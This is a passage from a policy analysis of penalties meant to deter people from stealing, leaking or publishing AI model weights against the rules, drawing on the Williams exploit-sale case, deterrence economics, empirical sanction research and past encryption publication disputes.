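Naming a responsible manager doesn't help much if that manager is the thief. Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence company L3Harris. Trenchant makes exploits, pieces of code that use flaws in software to break into devices. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) reports that Williams worked for ASD, Australia's signals intelligence agency, from about 2007 to the mid-2010s.

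Over three years Williams stole eight exploit components that his employer meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies. He sold them under written contracts to a Russian broker, which promised him further payments for technical support. Uren identifies the broker as Operation Zero, which claims to resell exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the price at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. Prosecutors said Williams was in charge of the company's 2024 investigation into a leak.

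He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets and admitted costing his employer $35 million. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release. He also had to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house, and luxury goods including watches and jewellery. CyberScoop reported that the US Treasury also sanctioned the broker. The State Department's action against Sergey Zelenyuk arose from the same case.

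Williams's prison term is more than seven times as long as Ding's, although both men were convicted under the same trade-secret statute. Federal sentencing guidelines depend heavily on financial loss, and Williams had admitted to a very large loss. Ding's very low standard range suggests that the court attributed little or no loss to his theft. The sentence for someone who leaks weights could also depend on what a court thinks the weights were worth, which the leaker can hardly predict.

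His case is probably the closest match here to a theft of model weights. Like weights, exploits are files that a buyer can keep using after the thief goes to prison, and the potential harm reaches far beyond the company that lost them. The forfeiture also took away much of what he had gained, which matters when the motive is money. But neither his background in intelligence nor the threat of prison stopped him from selling for three years, and he was also the person best placed to detect the theft.

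The table leaves out Williams, whom prosecutors pursued under ordinary trade-secret law and not through a system of bars.

| Field | Who is checked | Who keeps the list | What triggers a bar | Is the employer punished too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select agents (US) | Everyone with access, and the laboratory's responsible officials | The government records approvals; there is no public list of restricted persons | Meeting the definition of a restricted person, such as through a felony indictment | Yes: fines, or suspension of the laboratory's work |
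| Federally funded biology (US) | The lead scientist's project and key staff | Funding agencies keep attestations; no public list of banned scientists is known | Breaking the 2025 order or the 2026 policy, including failure to report | Yes: it can lose funding for up to five years |
| NIH genomic data | The researcher, the project and the institution | NIH | Breaking the data-use agreement | It can be, because it signs the agreement |
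| Official statistics (US and UK) | The researcher and the project | The statistics authority; the UK register is public | Breaking the access terms; unlawful disclosure is also a crime | Sometimes, through loss of access |
| Nuclear plants (US) | Everyone with unescorted access | Operators share access records; the NRC publishes its orders | Deliberate misconduct, or a failed access or drug check | Yes: fines and, at worst, loss of the licence |
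| Brokers (US) | Everyone who registers | FINRA, largely in public | Serious misconduct, or refusal to cooperate with an inquiry | Yes, if it broke the rules or employs a barred person |
| Senior managers (UK finance) | Senior managers by the regulator; other key staff by the firm | The Financial Conduct Authority, in public | A finding that the person is not fit to work in finance | Yes, often with a far larger fine |

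## In theory, when does punishing a person deter more than fining the organisation?

A penalty on a person should deter more than a fine on their organisation if the person gains from the offence and the employer can't make them lose more than they gained. Legal scholars have mostly argued for penalties on both, because the organisation is often best placed to catch the offender. These conclusions come from models of how people respond to incentives, and nobody appears to have tested them on AI leaks.

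### Gain, probability and punishment

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, applies ordinary economics to crime. People commit an offence if they expect it to leave them better off than anything else they could do with their time. The value of an offence to the offender is:

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

- *p* is the probability of conviction.
- *f* is the punishment, converted into the sum of money that the offender would find equally painful to lose.
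- *Y* is what the offender gets out of the offence, in money or in satisfaction.
- *U* is how much a given sum is worth to that person, which allows for people who hate taking risks and people who enjoy it.

The first half of the formula covers the case where a court convicts the offender, and the second half covers the case where they get away with it. Under the formula, someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk offends if their gain, beyond what they could get legally, is larger than p × f, the expected punishment.

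The gain from an AI leak needs to include satisfaction, because an engineer who posts weights online out of conviction might value the result, or the admiration of strangers, at tens of thousands of dollars. The cost of a punishment also varies from person to person. Becker lists restrictions on occupation among the common punishments, and notes that prison costs more for people who could earn more outside it. By the same reasoning, a two-year bar from AI work would cost a senior researcher far more than a student.

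A government could double the punishment and catch half as many offenders, which would leave the expected punishment unchanged and save money on investigators. Becker shows that this would be a stronger deterrent for people who dislike risk, but a weaker one for people who enjoy it. It also works only if offenders have enough to lose.

### The case for fining only the organisation

If an AI developer had to pay for all the harm that followed whenever one of its employees leaked a model, its managers would have a financial reason to prevent leaks. They also know much better than a regulator which employees can copy what.

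*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) describes four ways a firm's liability can deter its employees. The firm may be able to identify and discipline an offender more cheaply than the state can. It can make the offence harder, which at an AI company might mean requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights. It can make discovery more likely, for example by keeping and reading access logs. Employees are also more likely to believe the firm's warnings if they know the firm would lose money by ignoring a breach.

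Liability also affects how much risky business a firm does. A developer that had to pay for leaks might give early access to fewer partners or charge them more for it. The government would only need to estimate the harm and charge the firm for it, without deciding which security measures were best or which employee to blame. Estimating the harm from a leaked model would be hard, though, especially if nobody had misused it yet.

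### What an employer can't take away

An employer has limited power to punish an employee. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, point out that dismissal hurts less if the person can find another job, and that a firm can't recover more in court than the person has. They give the example of a tanker captain, who could cause an oil spill costing hundreds of millions of dollars but owns only a tiny fraction of that. An engineer with access to a frontier model's weights could likewise cause far more damage than they could pay for.

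They illustrate the problem with invented figures. A careless employee has a 4% chance of causing an accident that does $500,000 of harm. Taking care would cut the chance to 1% but cost the employee $2,000 in effort. Care is worthwhile because it prevents $15,000 of expected harm. But if the worst the firm can do is withhold the employee's pay of about $32,000, taking care saves the employee only 3% of that on average, or about $970. That is less than the $2,000 of effort, so the employee doesn't take care.

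If the employee also faces a $100,000 fine that only the state can collect, they have about $133,000 at stake, including slightly higher pay. Taking care then saves them $4,000, which makes it worth the effort. The firm has to pay higher wages to people who risk a fine, but it has fewer accidents to pay for, so its total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000.

The example works only if the state can collect money that the firm cannot. Polinsky and Shavell think this is realistic because a court can jail someone for not paying a criminal fine, so the person has a strong reason to use up their savings and borrow from relatives. A firm that wins a civil case has to find the person's assets itself.

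Fining the firm even more would not usually solve the problem. A firm that pays for the full harm already has good reason to do whatever it can to control its employees. Polinsky and Shavell make an exception for firms that often escape liability. If a firm pays for only one accident in four, the fine should be four times the harm.

A firm that pays more than its competitors gives employees more to lose if they are dismissed. AI companies that pay partly in shares, which employees forfeit if they leave too early, may get some of this effect. But Arlen and Kraakman note that high pay is an expensive way to deter people, because the firm also has to pay more to employees who would have behaved anyway. High pay also does little to deter someone who expects to lose their job. The same would be true of someone who already plans to leave, as Linwei Ding apparently did.

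Fines on individuals are also limited by what the person can pay. A $5 million fine deters someone who can pay only $200,000 no more than a $200,000 fine would. In such cases, Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) suggest that prison may be the second-best option. Barring people from working in the industry could also deter those with few savings, because they would lose future pay. But both penalties impose a cost on society, whereas a fine mostly transfers money.

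### When somebody else pays

A personal fine does little to punish an employee if the employer pays it. The employer might promise in advance to cover the employee's penalties (an indemnity) or buy insurance that covers them. Polinsky and Shavell don't object to this as long as the firm and the employee together pay for the full harm. Their model concerns accidents, and employees who face large fines for accidents may need some protection from bad luck.

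For deliberate offences, by contrast, Arlen and Kraakman argue that a firm will not compensate employees for the risk of punishment if it doesn't want them to commit the offence. No AI company would promise to pay the fines of an engineer who stole its weights. But a company that wanted to publish a forbidden model might well promise to pay the fine of the executive who approved it, and the personal fine would then fall on the company. For roughly this reason, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their staff. Nobody can serve a prison sentence on an executive's behalf, although a company could keep paying an executive who had been barred.

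Even without an indemnity, a manager may gain from an offence that shareholders pay for. For example, an executive's bonus might depend on releasing a model this year. He could release it in breach of a government order, collect the bonus and move to another company. Three years later, a court might fine his old employer.

*The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Arlen, 2012) recommends tying managers' pay to long-term results so that they have less to gain from this kind of offence. But a manager who expects to leave before the fine arrives may still take the risk. According to *Criminally Bad Management* (Buell, 2017), civil liability and pay arrangements have only limited effects on managers' behaviour. A fine on the company should work better if the person running it also owns most of it, because that person then bears most of the loss.

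### Why punish both?

The expected penalty for an offence depends on both how severe the punishment is and how likely the offender is to receive it. The state can impose harsher punishments than an employer can, but it often needs the employer's help to identify the offender, as it did with Ding. So Arlen argues that deliberate corporate crime calls for penalties on the individuals responsible, along with liability that gives the firm a reason to help catch them.

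The two penalties don't have to follow the same rule. Polinsky and Shavell would make the firm pay for an accident even if nobody was careless, but punish employees only if they fell below a required standard of care. An employee who can avoid punishment by meeting the standard has a strong reason to do so, and the state seldom has to punish employees. This rule for employees would suit a head of security better than a thief, since the head of security's likely offence is neglect.

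Corporate liability can also discourage a firm from looking for offences. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) is an early statement of this problem. If a firm must pay for every offence that comes to light, monitoring its employees helps the government build a case against it. Monitoring also deters some employees from offending, which saves the firm money, so whether the firm monitors less depends on which effect is larger.

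The problem is worse once the firm has found misconduct. Suppose an AI company discovers that an employee has leaked a model, and the fine is $10 million. If it reports the leak, it will certainly pay the fine. If it keeps quiet, the government has only a 20% chance of finding out, so the expected cost is $2 million. The $10 million is invented, but the 20% comes from an example in Arlen's 2012 article. She concludes that the government would have to cut the fine to less than a fifth of the full amount for firms that report and cooperate, or they would do better to say nothing.

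In 1991 the US Sentencing Commission introduced lower fines for companies that had good compliance programmes, reported offences or cooperated. Arlen argues that the reductions were too small, particularly for large firms whose managers were involved. Crimes at publicly traded companies went on for as long as before, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the guidelines did little to speed up detection. From 1999 the Justice Department offered a bigger incentive by encouraging prosecutors not to charge companies that cooperated.

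Arlen and Kraakman proposed giving firms a duty to monitor their staff, report offences and cooperate. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen explained that a firm that did all three would avoid criminal liability but still pay civil penalties. She does not think civil penalties should replace criminal ones altogether, and argues in *Countering Capture* (2022) that relying on civil penalties alone would make it easier for companies to use political influence to weaken enforcement.

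Very harsh penalties can also backfire. Hamdani and Klement argue that such penalties may discourage monitoring within professional firms, such as accountancy partnerships. The same might happen at an AI company facing the "corporate death penalty" that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed, because its managers could be reluctant to investigate something that might close the company.

For AI leaks, this suggests that the penalty for hiding a theft of weights should be much larger than the penalty for suffering one and reporting it promptly. The FRONTIER Act's proposed penalty for failing to report would fit this approach, whereas California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to report a theft that has hurt nobody.

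### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A researcher at an AI company is thinking of leaking a model. The leak is worth the equivalent of $30,000 to her, and she believes she has a 10% chance of getting caught. The penalty is a two-year bar from AI work, which would cost her $800,000. The expected cost is 10% of that, or $80,000, so she doesn't leak the model.

Now suppose her employer would dismiss her but a rival would hire her within weeks, because there is no bar or nobody enforces it. She would lose only $40,000, so the expected cost falls to $4,000 and she leaks the model. The table shows what happens if the probability changes.

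| Chance of getting caught | Expected cost if the bar holds | Expected cost if a rival hires her |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $16,000: she leaks | $800: she leaks |
| 5% | $40,000: deterred | $2,000: she leaks |
| 10% | $80,000: deterred | $4,000: she leaks |
| 50% | $400,000: deterred | $20,000: she leaks |
| 80% | $640,000: deterred | $32,000: deterred |

The bar deters her if the chance of getting caught is above 3.75%. Without the bar, that chance would have to be above 75%, which seems optimistic given that Google took 19 months to notice Ding's uploads.

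A large fine might not make up for the missing bar. Suppose the court fines her $5 million but can collect only $200,000. Including the $40,000 from losing her job, she stands to lose $240,000. At a 10% chance of getting caught, her expected loss is $24,000, so she still leaks the model. Raising the fine to $50 million would make no difference, because the court could still collect only $200,000.

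The example also shows why it can help to punish both the person and the organisation. At a 2% chance of getting caught, even the bar doesn't deter her. If the government threatened to fine her employer for poor security, the company might improve its logs and raise the chance to 5%. With better logs but no bar, her expected cost is $2,000. With better logs and the bar, it is $40,000, and she leaves the model alone. The threat to her employer could also work without frightening her, if it led the company to keep the weights where she couldn't copy them.

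Punishing a person deters less when they have more to gain. Peter Williams stole hacking tools from his employer and sold them for up to $4 million. With a 10% chance of getting caught, a person who stood to gain $4 million and had no particular fear of risk would go ahead unless the punishment cost them more than $40 million. It is hard to see how any bar could cost that much, so deterring thieves like Williams would require a much higher chance of catching them.

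### Applying this to the four acts

When an insider steals weights, the employer is usually a victim. Arlen and Kraakman explain that a firm is generally liable for an employee's deliberate offence only if the employee meant to benefit the firm, so the employer would not normally be liable for a theft like Ding's. The government could still fine the employer for poor security, or punish a company that received the material. The employer already has a reason to protect its secrets, but a leak might harm the public far more than the company, and a fine could make the employer take some of that extra harm into account. None of these penalties falls directly on the thief, so a personal penalty can add a lot of deterrence.

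If someone at a university laboratory or outside evaluator copies weights that the organisation received lawfully, it can be useful to punish either the person or the organisation. The organisation signed the terms and could lose its access, which gives its managers and staff a reason to watch their colleagues. That may help even if the developer can trace the leak to the organisation but not to a person. Strangers who repost the file have no such organisation to punish.

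Penalties on organisations work least well against outsiders who use a hosted model without permission. If someone guesses the model's network location and tries it out at home, there is no employer or sponsor to fine for it. The government could fine the developer for leaving the model exposed, but the user would lose nothing. The contractor's friends in the Claude Mythos Preview case were in a similar position, although a penalty on a supplier might have made the contractor herself more careful. Since curious users have little to gain, a fairly mild personal penalty might deter them if they expected to receive it.

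A fine on the organisation works best when a company publishes a model against the rules. The company chose to publish and expected to profit, so a large enough fine can remove the profit. A personal penalty is still useful if the executive would keep a bonus while shareholders paid the fine, or if the company is a start-up with too little money to pay it. If a researcher publishes a forbidden model alone, there is no organisation to fine.

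## What does the evidence show about deterrence by personal sanctions?

Research on ordinary crime suggests that raising the chance of getting caught deters people more than lengthening the sentence. Researchers have not found that punishment alone reliably deters business crime, though it seems to help a little when combined with other measures. The penalties on scientists and senior bankers are the most similar to those an AI researcher might face, but most of the research on them covers what happened to people after a penalty, or what managers told a regulator. Neither kind of evidence shows how many other people the penalties deterred. These findings all apply to AI leaks only by analogy.

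### Ordinary crime

Comparing places with harsh and mild sentences is a poor way to measure deterrence, because prison also prevents crime by keeping offenders locked up. Crime affects punishment too, since a state with a lot of burglary may jail more burglars. The criminologist Nagin therefore gives little weight to studies that compare crime rates with imprisonment rates. In *Deterrence*, a chapter that restates his 2013 review of the field, he relies instead on five studies that he finds convincing.

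The best designed of these studies is a randomised trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, who tested ways of getting people to pay fines that a court had already imposed. An imminent threat of jail worked well, even when the jail term would be short. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells". The trial's main weakness as evidence about leaks is that the court already knew who these people were, so they had no hope of going unnoticed, and they could avoid jail by paying.

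Helland and Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. They compared people who had two strikes with people who had one strike and had stood trial for a second, but were convicted of a less serious offence. The two groups were similar in age, race and time already spent in prison. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among those with two strikes, so the threat apparently deterred some people, though the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see. Helland and Tabarrok also estimated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented.

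The other three studies found no deterrent effect:

- Raphael and Ludwig examined a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that sent people with a criminal record to federal court for gun crimes, where sentences were much longer. They compared adults with juveniles, and Richmond with cities where gun killings had followed a similar trend.
- Lee and McCrary used individual crime histories from Florida to see whether offending dropped suddenly at 18, when offenders start to face adult courts. The drop was tiny and could easily have been chance.
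- Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young men. On reaching adulthood in law, they put their chance of going to jail for stealing a car 5.2 percentage points higher than before, but there was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes. This study depends on people reporting their own offences honestly.

Nagin concludes that introducing a short jail term where there was no penalty can deter a good deal, but that adding years to an already long sentence deters little, if at all. If the same is true of AI leaks, raising the maximum sentence from ten years to 20 would deter much less than making sure that leakers face some penalty.

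He also refines the old idea that certainty matters more than severity, arguing that the certainty of being caught is what deters people. Someone who is arrested can lose their job, friends and standing in the community before any court reaches a verdict, and these informal penalties may be far greater than the official one. An engineer might well fear a public accusation more than a fine for this reason.

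The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work for policymakers, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". But Nagin points out that being caught deters people only if it leads to something unpleasant, such as jail in the trial on unpaid fines.

A later review by Tyler (2024) also ranks certainty of punishment first, speed second and severity last. Nagin is less sure about speed. Researchers have studied it less, partly because it is hard to measure, and theory doesn't clearly predict its effect. Anyone would rather pay a fine later, but some people would rather get a prison sentence over with. The case for punishing AI leaks quickly is therefore weaker than the case for catching more of the people responsible.

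### Corporate crime

A start-up founder with a law degree may respond to threats differently from an 18-year-old car thief, so research on business crime might be a better guide. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) pooled the results of studies on how laws, inspections and punishments affect corporate crime. They searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies, though many did not report enough data to calculate an effect.

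The table shows their results from studies that measured people or companies at one point in time and reported correlations. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Positive numbers here mean that offending was lower where the measure was higher. The brackets show the range in which the true average plausibly lies.

| Measure | Offending by individuals | Offending by companies |
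|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14), 11 results | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.18), 10 results |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 0.10 (0.00 to 0.19), 2 results | −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.06), 18 results |
| Several kinds of measure together | 0.10 (0.00 to 0.19), 5 results | 0.11 (0.01 to 0.22), 6 results |

For punitive sanctions, both ranges include zero. A correlation of 0.03 would explain less than a tenth of one per cent of the variation in offending. The ranges also include modest benefits, so this doesn't prove that punishment has no effect. The few studies that followed offending over time were inconclusive. The two on individuals gave a similar average with a much wider range, and the two on companies pointed slightly towards more offending.

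Only the combined measures had a small, statistically significant effect on both individuals and companies. Eight studies of inspections that compared groups of companies rather than reporting correlations found a large deterrent effect, but the 18 in the table found none.

Across the review, 16 of the 25 average effects pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. More rigorous studies tended to find less deterrence. In the two categories where Simpson and colleagues could compare designs, experiments showed weaker deterrence than other studies. Some studies measured only what people said they would do in an imagined situation. A manager who tells a researcher that she would never fix prices might still do it when her bonus depends on it.

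*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, 2016), a later version of the analysis based on 80 effects from 58 studies, again reports a consistent effect only for combined measures. Inspections and penalties plausibly work better together, since an inspection raises the chance of getting caught and a penalty makes getting caught matter. However, all the studies of combined measures that Simpson and colleagues could average used data from a single point in time, so they can't show that the measures caused the difference.

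This research has two limitations as evidence about personal sanctions on AI researchers. The table's column on individuals covers offences by individuals, whether or not the penalty fell on them personally, so the table doesn't compare fining a manager with fining the company. Simpson and colleagues also left out offences that people commit mainly for their own benefit. Their results are relevant to an executive who publishes a forbidden model to help the company, but not to an engineer who steals the weights and sells them.

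Clawback lets a company take back pay that an executive has already received. Research on it comes closer to isolating the effect of a penalty on a person. Accounting researchers have found that American companies that adopted clawback voluntarily later had to correct their published accounts less often. But companies that chose the policy may have been growing more careful anyway. Some also seem to have switched to ways of meeting profit targets that clawback doesn't cover, such as cutting research spending.

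### Scientists after a misconduct finding

Several studies have followed scientists whom the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) had sanctioned, to check whether a finding of research fraud ends a scientist's career, as people often assume. These studies measure how much the penalty harms the punished person, which matters for deterrence, but not whether other scientists behaved better because of it.

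Redman and Merz identified 43 scientists with advanced degrees whom ORI had found guilty of misconduct between 1994 and 2001. About two-thirds had temporarily lost access to federal grants and contracts. According to *Scientific Misconduct* (2008), an announcement from Redman's university, Wayne State, the researchers traced 28 of them. Of the 23 who had worked at universities, ten were still in academia and eight had moved to industry. Half of the scientists continued to publish, averaging one paper a year.

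Most of those who agreed to an interview said they still had useful careers. Many others refused, some saying they wanted to put the past behind them. The interviews may therefore make life after a misconduct finding look easier than it was.

Galbraith's *Life After Research Misconduct* examined a much larger group of 284 researchers whom ORI had sanctioned. He searched public databases for later publications, grants and other signs of research, and found some for 134 of them (47%). Together they had received more than $123 million in federal support for their later work. The Scientist's *US Researchers Found Guilty of Misconduct Collectively Awarded $101 Million* reports that 17 people received $101 million of this, and that only 8% of the sanctioned researchers later won NIH funding.

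The damage looks far worse in *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* (2014). Stern, Casadevall and colleagues counted publications by 44 faculty members and found that 24 published nothing in the three years after ORI's report. They also used a different database to follow 35 investigators over their whole careers, including those who had changed university. The median investigator published 92% less per year after the finding. NIH funding for sanctioned lead researchers was about 70% lower in the five years after the finding than in the five years before.

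These results are compatible, because a scientist who used to publish three papers a year and has published only one since would count as active in Galbraith's study but show a severe decline in the one by Stern and colleagues. Some of the decline might have happened without ORI. Funding had already begun to fall before the reports came out, perhaps because universities were investigating by then, or because scientists who were losing their grants were more tempted to cheat.

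The official penalty is mild by comparison. Three years of supervision or a three-year funding ban made up 65% of ORI's sanctions, according to Retraction Watch's *What analyzing 30 years of US federal research misconduct sanctions revealed* (2023). If a three-year penalty often comes with a lasting collapse in output, employers and colleagues probably impose much of the punishment. McCook, in *Life After Fraud*, describes how a scientist can lose a job because an internet search brings up a misconduct finding 20 years later. This fits Nagin's point about informal sanctions.

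Even so, few scientists who cheat seem to face any of these consequences. Stern and colleagues cite surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to falsifying or manipulating data at least once, whereas journals retract less than 0.02% of published data for misconduct. These figures don't give a detection rate, because one counts scientists and the other counts published data.

A survey of 6,200 medical residents in southwest China came closer to testing whether fear of a penalty affects behaviour. *Knowledge, attitudes and practices about research misconduct among medical residents* grouped them by how serious they thought the consequences of misconduct were. Of those who rated the seriousness low, 93% admitted to some misconduct, compared with 30% of those who rated it high.

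The gap is very large, but deterrence may not explain it. Residents who had broken the rules and got away with it may have concluded that the consequences were slight. In the same survey, 57% of residents who had taken a course on research integrity admitted to misconduct, compared with 31% of those who hadn't. The courses probably didn't cause the misconduct, since residents who do more research probably take more courses and also have more chances to cheat.

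The evidence on bars from drug research has a similar gap. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office audited how long FDA debarment and disqualification took, but not whether the threat of them reduced fraud. A reasonable test might use the April 2012 change that extended disqualification for one kind of product to all the others. Investigators who ran both drug and device trials then had more to lose, while those who ran only drug trials had about as much to lose as before. If inspectors found fewer violations after the change in the first group but not in the second, the threat of a wider bar would be a plausible explanation.

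### Britain's senior managers

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives personally responsible for parts of a bank. The *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's regulatory arm, is generally positive. The authority surveyed 140 banks and insurers, and 94% of the senior managers who responded and 96% of the firms said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better.

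These answers are weak evidence that the regime deterred misconduct. The people answering needed the regulator's approval to hold their jobs, and the regulator was asking whether its own rules worked. A manager might have worried that saying nothing had changed would lead to further questions. The survey also asked about behaviour in general, so nobody had to name anything they had stopped doing. The regulator itself urged caution in interpreting a survey of firms that it regulates. Reid adds, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, that the survey covered less than 10% of the firms that the regulator supervises.

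The authority also cited an independent survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Employees had less reason than their managers to give answers that would please the regulator, but the survey covered a growing range of firms, which could account for some of the rise. It also didn't measure how often senior leaders broke rules.

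The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) did its own review three years after the regime began. Its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* is based on interviews with 45 people at 15 firms and other organisations, and officials did not check the answers against documents. Most firms had started trying to change their culture before the regime existed, and the FCA could not tell how much the regime had added.

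Some firms told the FCA that an initial "culture of fear" had largely disappeared. The Prudential Regulation Authority also noticed that the early nervousness had worn off. Less fear is probably good for the managers and for honest discussion within banks, but deterrence depends on people being at least a little afraid of the penalty. If the fear faded because managers saw that hardly anybody was punished, the regime may deter less than it did in 2016.

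Enforcement has been rare. By September 2020, according to the FCA, its investigations under the regime had led to one fine on an individual and a second penalty that its recipient was contesting, with 21 investigations still open. JD Supra (2024) counted only three successful cases by either regulator against senior managers for breaking the conduct rules since 2016. The third was against the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, who paid £118,808 and agreed not to work in any regulated role.

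Investigations are more common than penalties. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* reported that the FCA had opened 68 investigations since 2017, but that only two people had received final notices, the documents that impose a penalty. New cases against senior managers fell from 12 in 2022 to 11 in 2023 and one in 2024, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2024). Firms also rarely report their own senior managers. Of the 5,933 reports of broken conduct rules that firms sent the FCA in 2024, only 31 concerned senior managers, according to City AM's *Number of FCA complaints about bosses ‘suspiciously’ low*.

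The law firm Latham & Watkins says regulators have acknowledged that the regime has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of fines. That may be true, but the small number of fines doesn't prove it, just as the FDA's few debarments don't prove that debarment deters. Fines may also be rare because managers hid misconduct well, firms preferred not to report their bosses, or regulators found the cases too hard to prove.

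Employers also imposed penalties. Between 2014 and 2018, banks and insurers reported cutting the bonus or other variable pay of someone responsible after nearly 400 incidents. The Prudential Regulation Authority could not confirm that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent, because its rules on pay predated the regime. Still, a banker deciding whether to ignore a warning had much more reason to expect a smaller bonus than a regulator's fine.

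Crosby (2026) reports in *FCA Eyes Higher Fines After Setbacks In Staley Case* that the FCA plans to raise its fines on individuals after a series of legal setbacks reduced them. If Nagin's findings apply to bankers, the FCA would probably deter more misconduct by winning more cases than by raising fines.

A better test of the regime would compare firms that came under it at different times. Banks did so in March 2016, but most of the other firms that the FCA regulates, such as asset managers, didn't until December 2019. If misconduct fell at banks between those dates but not at asset managers, that would be stronger evidence than there is now that the regime reduced it. The official evaluations relied on surveys, interviews and regulatory records instead.

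### What carries over to a leak of weights

The finding about certainty probably transfers best, since people who don't expect to get caught have little reason to care about the penalty. But much of the research concerns crimes that police can make riskier by patrolling a street. The nearest equivalents at an AI company, such as access logs and watermarked copies, can deter only employees who know about them. Even then, colleagues who knew how long Google took to catch Linwei Ding might not have been much deterred by its monitoring.

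If adding penalties brings diminishing returns, it would make sense to start with people who now face no known penalty, such as the group that used Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Unauthorised use of a hosted model resembles the offences that criminologists have studied, because it leaves records and can happen often enough for people to learn that a penalty usually follows. Theft of weights is less like them, because it is a single act that the thief may spend months preparing and need never repeat.

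Because nobody can recall published weights, nearly all the value of a penalty has to come from deterring others before they release anything. Whether it stops the leaker from reoffending matters less than it does in ordinary crime, where a burglar who stops after one conviction spares many future victims. Nagin and two colleagues found that prison doesn't seem to reduce reoffending anyway, and may slightly increase it.

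The findings of the trial on unpaid fines may still apply between copying and publication. Ding uploaded files for almost a year, and nobody is known to have published them. If a developer finds a thief at that stage, a court could order the person to hand over every copy and threaten to jail them immediately if they refuse. As in the trial, the court would know whom to punish, and the person could avoid jail by complying. But a court can't check whether someone has kept a copy as easily as it can check whether they have paid a fine. Google had only Ding's signed statement that he had deleted his copies.

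The evidence on sanctioned scientists' career losses applies less well to frontier AI researchers, who mostly work in industry and don't depend on federal grants. Eight of the academics whom Redman and Merz traced had found new jobs in industry.

Leaks of weights are also too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison to show much. Suppose ten leaks happened in the five years before a new law and five in the five years after it. The law might have halved the number of leaks, but a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 30% of the time even if the law had no effect. The real numbers are smaller, and many thefts may never become known.

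Developers could get better evidence from minor offences, such as shared logins or attempts to open restricted files. A large company might record hundreds of these a year. It could announce a fixed penalty to some randomly chosen teams before the others, and compare how often people in each group broke the rules. A lower rate in the teams told first would show that the penalty deterred careless or curious employees, though an engineer with a foreign buyer might not respond the same way.

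## Have legal threats stopped people from publishing software?

Legal threats have sometimes stopped the person who received them, and they have deterred companies more than hobbyists. But in the best-known disputes, over encryption, DVD copying, printable guns and a cryptocurrency service, threats did not remove the software from circulation once it was public. Many of the publishers acted out of conviction. Their cases are only an analogy for AI models, but they are the closest historical test of whether threats would deter someone who would release a model because they believe in openness.

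A legal threat can stop the person it names from publishing software, stop other people from doing so, or make the software unavailable. People often confuse these effects, but a court may achieve one without the others. As with the AI leaks, the known cases leave out anyone a threat kept from publishing at all.

### Encryption

In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that encrypts emails so that only the intended recipient can read them. A bill then before the US Senate would have pressed makers of secure communication systems to let the government read messages. Zimmermann later said the bill was why he published when he did, so the prospect of a ban seems to have brought the release forward.

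Copies soon reached other countries. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it without a licence carried up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. Customs officials began investigating Zimmermann in 1993, but prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

The investigation didn't stop Zimmermann from working on encryption. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began distributing a new version of PGP in 1994 to people who said they were in the United States or Canada, and its press printed the program's code as a book the following year. Volunteers in Europe and New Zealand also worked on PGP, and American prosecutors could not easily reach them. Software companies were more compliant. Netscape, for example, offered foreign customers a version of its web browser with much weaker encryption.

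Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked for permission before publishing his encryption program. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the State Department refused to let Bernstein share the program or the academic paper describing it. He sued, arguing that the refusal violated his First Amendment right to free speech.

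In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with Bernstein about source code, the text that programmers write and read. The judges said that cryptographers use it to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. They did not extend the ruling to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the opinion's legal force. Before the rehearing, the government let Bernstein publish.

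Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course. He sued, and in 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not settle how much.

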